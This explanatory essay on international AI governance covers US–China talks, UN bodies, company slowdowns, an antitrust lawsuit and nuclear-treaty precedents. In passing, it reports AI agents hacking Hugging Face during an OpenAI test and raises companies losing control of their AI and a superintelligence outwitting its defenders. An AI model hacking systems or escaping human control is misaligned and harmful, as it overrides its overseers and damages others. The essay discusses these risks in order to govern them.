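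Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific promise. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). The promise resembles President Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the promise would work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would need access to command systems that both countries keep secret, and either country could change the software after the inspector left.

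These talks fall well short of the staged plan by Scher and colleagues, which begins with a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Trump and Xi have not announced such a promise, but the incident channel provides part of the plan's second stage, and officials could later use it to tell each other about large training runs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

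### What the UN can and cannot do

Many other governments are keener on controls. At the UN General Assembly in September, President Macron of France and President Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. According to Aguirre, the UN's scientific panel warned the same week that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The panel was responding to an incident in which AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test by OpenAI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, but not for binding limits.

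The General Assembly designed both the panel and the Global Dialogue to avoid telling governments what to do. The scientific panel has 40 members who serve as individuals, and its yearly report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The mandates of both bodies exclude military AI. Despite these limits, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Only one other country voted against, and 117 voted in favour.

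The General Assembly could go further by adopting the text of a treaty. When India blocked the nuclear test ban in the committee that had negotiated it, supporters took the text to the Assembly, which approved it in September 1996. But a treaty binds only the countries that join. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it or given up any weapons because of it. An AI treaty without the United States or China could have the same problem, although its members could still refuse to host large training runs or to let unsafe models into their markets.

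| Forum or promise | What it can do now | Could it lead to enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Let officials exchange views | Yes, if both presidents told officials to negotiate limits |
| Incident channel | Carry warnings and questions | Only as a support, for example by carrying notices of training runs |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Nothing until someone defines them | Yes, with an agreed text and inspections |
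| Human involvement in military decisions | State a shared intention | Unlikely, because inspectors could hardly check it |
| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence | No, though negotiators could use its findings |
| UN Global Dialogue | Host discussions | No |
| UN General Assembly | Recommend action or adopt a treaty text | Yes, but only against countries that join |
| UN Security Council | Impose binding sanctions | Yes, unless a permanent member uses its veto |

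The Super Intelligence Dialogue is the most promising of these because it brings together the two governments whose consent matters most. But the White House has said it must not turn into governance.

### China's position

China's public statements are more supportive of international control of AI than American ones, but they omit most of what enforcement would require. In September, Xi said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's foreign ministry published in October 2023, supports discussing an international institution for AI under the UN. It also calls for testing systems according to their risk, and opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with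 its headquarters in Shanghai.

These texts contain no offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres or to accept a ceiling on Chinese training runs. China's objection to technological monopolies also applies to a club of chip-making countries like the one Belfield proposes.

Chinese experts are suspicious of American motives. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage AI's risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead. Shen and Wang (2026) quote this view in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, and give some support for it. At the press conference where Trump talked about joint safeguards, he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" and signalled that the restrictions on advanced chips would stay. The United States had tightened those restrictions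 three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over them continued afterwards.

Nuclear diplomacy gives some idea of which AI limits China might refuse. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents held their first three-way summit during the Shenzhen visit (NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026)) and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But a Chinese commentator in the article by Shen and Wang rejects three-way negotiations at this stage as neither fair nor realistic, because China has far fewer warheads than the other two countries.

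The same reasoning would lead China to reject any AI treaty that froze each country's computing power at its present level, since the United States has far more. An unequal limit can also cause trouble later. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and Japanese resentment of this ratio helped end the treaty. An equal ceiling on training runs, as in MIRI's draft, would be easier for China to accept but harder for the United States, which would give up more.

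### Should there be a treaty at all?

People who want binding limits immediately think the limits will become harder to enforce as chips and better training methods spread. Aguirre wants every country to start now with its own laws. These would require companies to get a licence before developing or releasing a model, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself. Countries would also bar companies from their markets for failing to meet basic safety requirements. A government can begin without American or Chinese consent, but exclusion from the French or Brazilian market would not stop a company from building a dangerous model at home and using it internally. MIRI and others therefore also want a treaty between the United States and China.

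The Trump administration thinks it is safer to win the AI race. Bessent argued after the Shenzhen meeting that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). In terms of the game, the administration believes the prize is large and the danger small. This position is consistent, but a lead would not help if an American company lost control of its own AI.

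Some AI companies have tried to slow down without waiting for governments. In September Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Altman scaled back OpenAI's development, saying that no competitive pressure justified recklessness. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman endorsed industry-wide limits. Companies can start slowing down quickly, and they know more about their own models than any regulator does. But they face the same incentives as governments. Amodei warned in his announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, and a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a competitor.

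American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to slow down together. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

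A company may legally slow down on its own, and companies may lobby together for a law. An agreement between them to hold back their products carries much more legal risk, even if their motives are good. A law or treaty requiring the slowdown would largely remove this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than a deal with each other. The lawsuit therefore supports the case for binding rules, whatever the court decides.

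Other researchers think a ban would be premature. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that governments should regulate products rather than research. In 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that the debate about existential risk was very premature until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat. If he is right about language models, a treaty would impose large costs to prevent something that isn't close. But AI may not need to learn like an animal to be dangerous. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did not learn that way, and neither did the models that have produced groundbreaking mathematics. His argument is stronger against a ban lasting decades than against registering chips or inspecting the largest training runs, which would cost much less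 if he is right.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and would put more effort into adapting to them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They want to reform institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better-protected software and faster vaccine production would help even without a treaty, and no rival could veto them.

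Resilience could nevertheless make racing more tempting. If better defences halved the cost of a catastrophe in the earlier game, from 100 points to 50, a government would prefer racing alone to mutual restraint at any danger below

30 / (30 + 50) ≈ 38%

instead of 23%. Both countries would still be safer at most levels of danger, and governments can strengthen their defences while they negotiate. But resilience is a weak substitute for a treaty if the danger is a superintelligence that can outwit the people defending against it.

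### What could bring more countries in?

Access to chips and models is the most obvious inducement. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have let it do, in return for nuclear cooperation with the United States. It now has four large power reactors. The deal shows that a country will accept strict limits to get a technology it wants. But the Emirates can ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal, and one generous exception could undo a set of AI agreements in the same way. Current American policy makes the offer harder to believe. In November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Shen and Wang.

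Security guarantees have a mixed record. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after the United States, Britain and Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. South Korea had a more convincing guarantee when the United States persuaded it to abandon a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, because the two countries had a defence treaty and tens of thousands of American troops were stationed there. A country that gave up advanced AI would want similarly convincing protection against a rival's AI attacks, such as defensive systems already running on its own networks.

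Trade penalties work best on countries that are not too large or too useful to punish. In 1993 the United States formally found that China and Taiwan were undermining the endangered species treaty by allowing trade in rhino horn and tiger parts. The following year it banned wildlife imports from Taiwan but not from China. Taiwan tightened enforcement, and the United States lifted the ban in 1995. Penalties might similarly persuade a small country to stop hosting unregulated data centres, but they are unlikely to force the United States or China to join a treaty.

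Public opinion helped bring about the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. Fallout from tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth, and by the late 1950s large protests were taking place in several countries. The treaty stopped most of the fallout, and public interest faded even though testing continued underground. Public concern about AI could similarly lead governments to deal with the harms voters can see and leave secret training runs alone. Public concern would also put more pressure on Washington than on Beijing, though the Soviet government signed the test ban without having to face voters.

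A serious accident can speed up diplomacy. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Exactly five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to report nuclear accidents quickly and one on helping each other respond. The reporting convention took effect that October. But neither convention gave inspectors the power to close a dangerous reactor, and the nuclear safety treaty that followed in 1994 relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties. The Hugging Face hack has had a comparable effect so far. It was followed by warnings and plans for an incident channel, but no limits on AI.

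The two Chernobyl conventions were ready so soon partly because negotiators could start from guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The existing drafts of an AI treaty could be useful in the same way after an AI accident, provided that people could recover from it.
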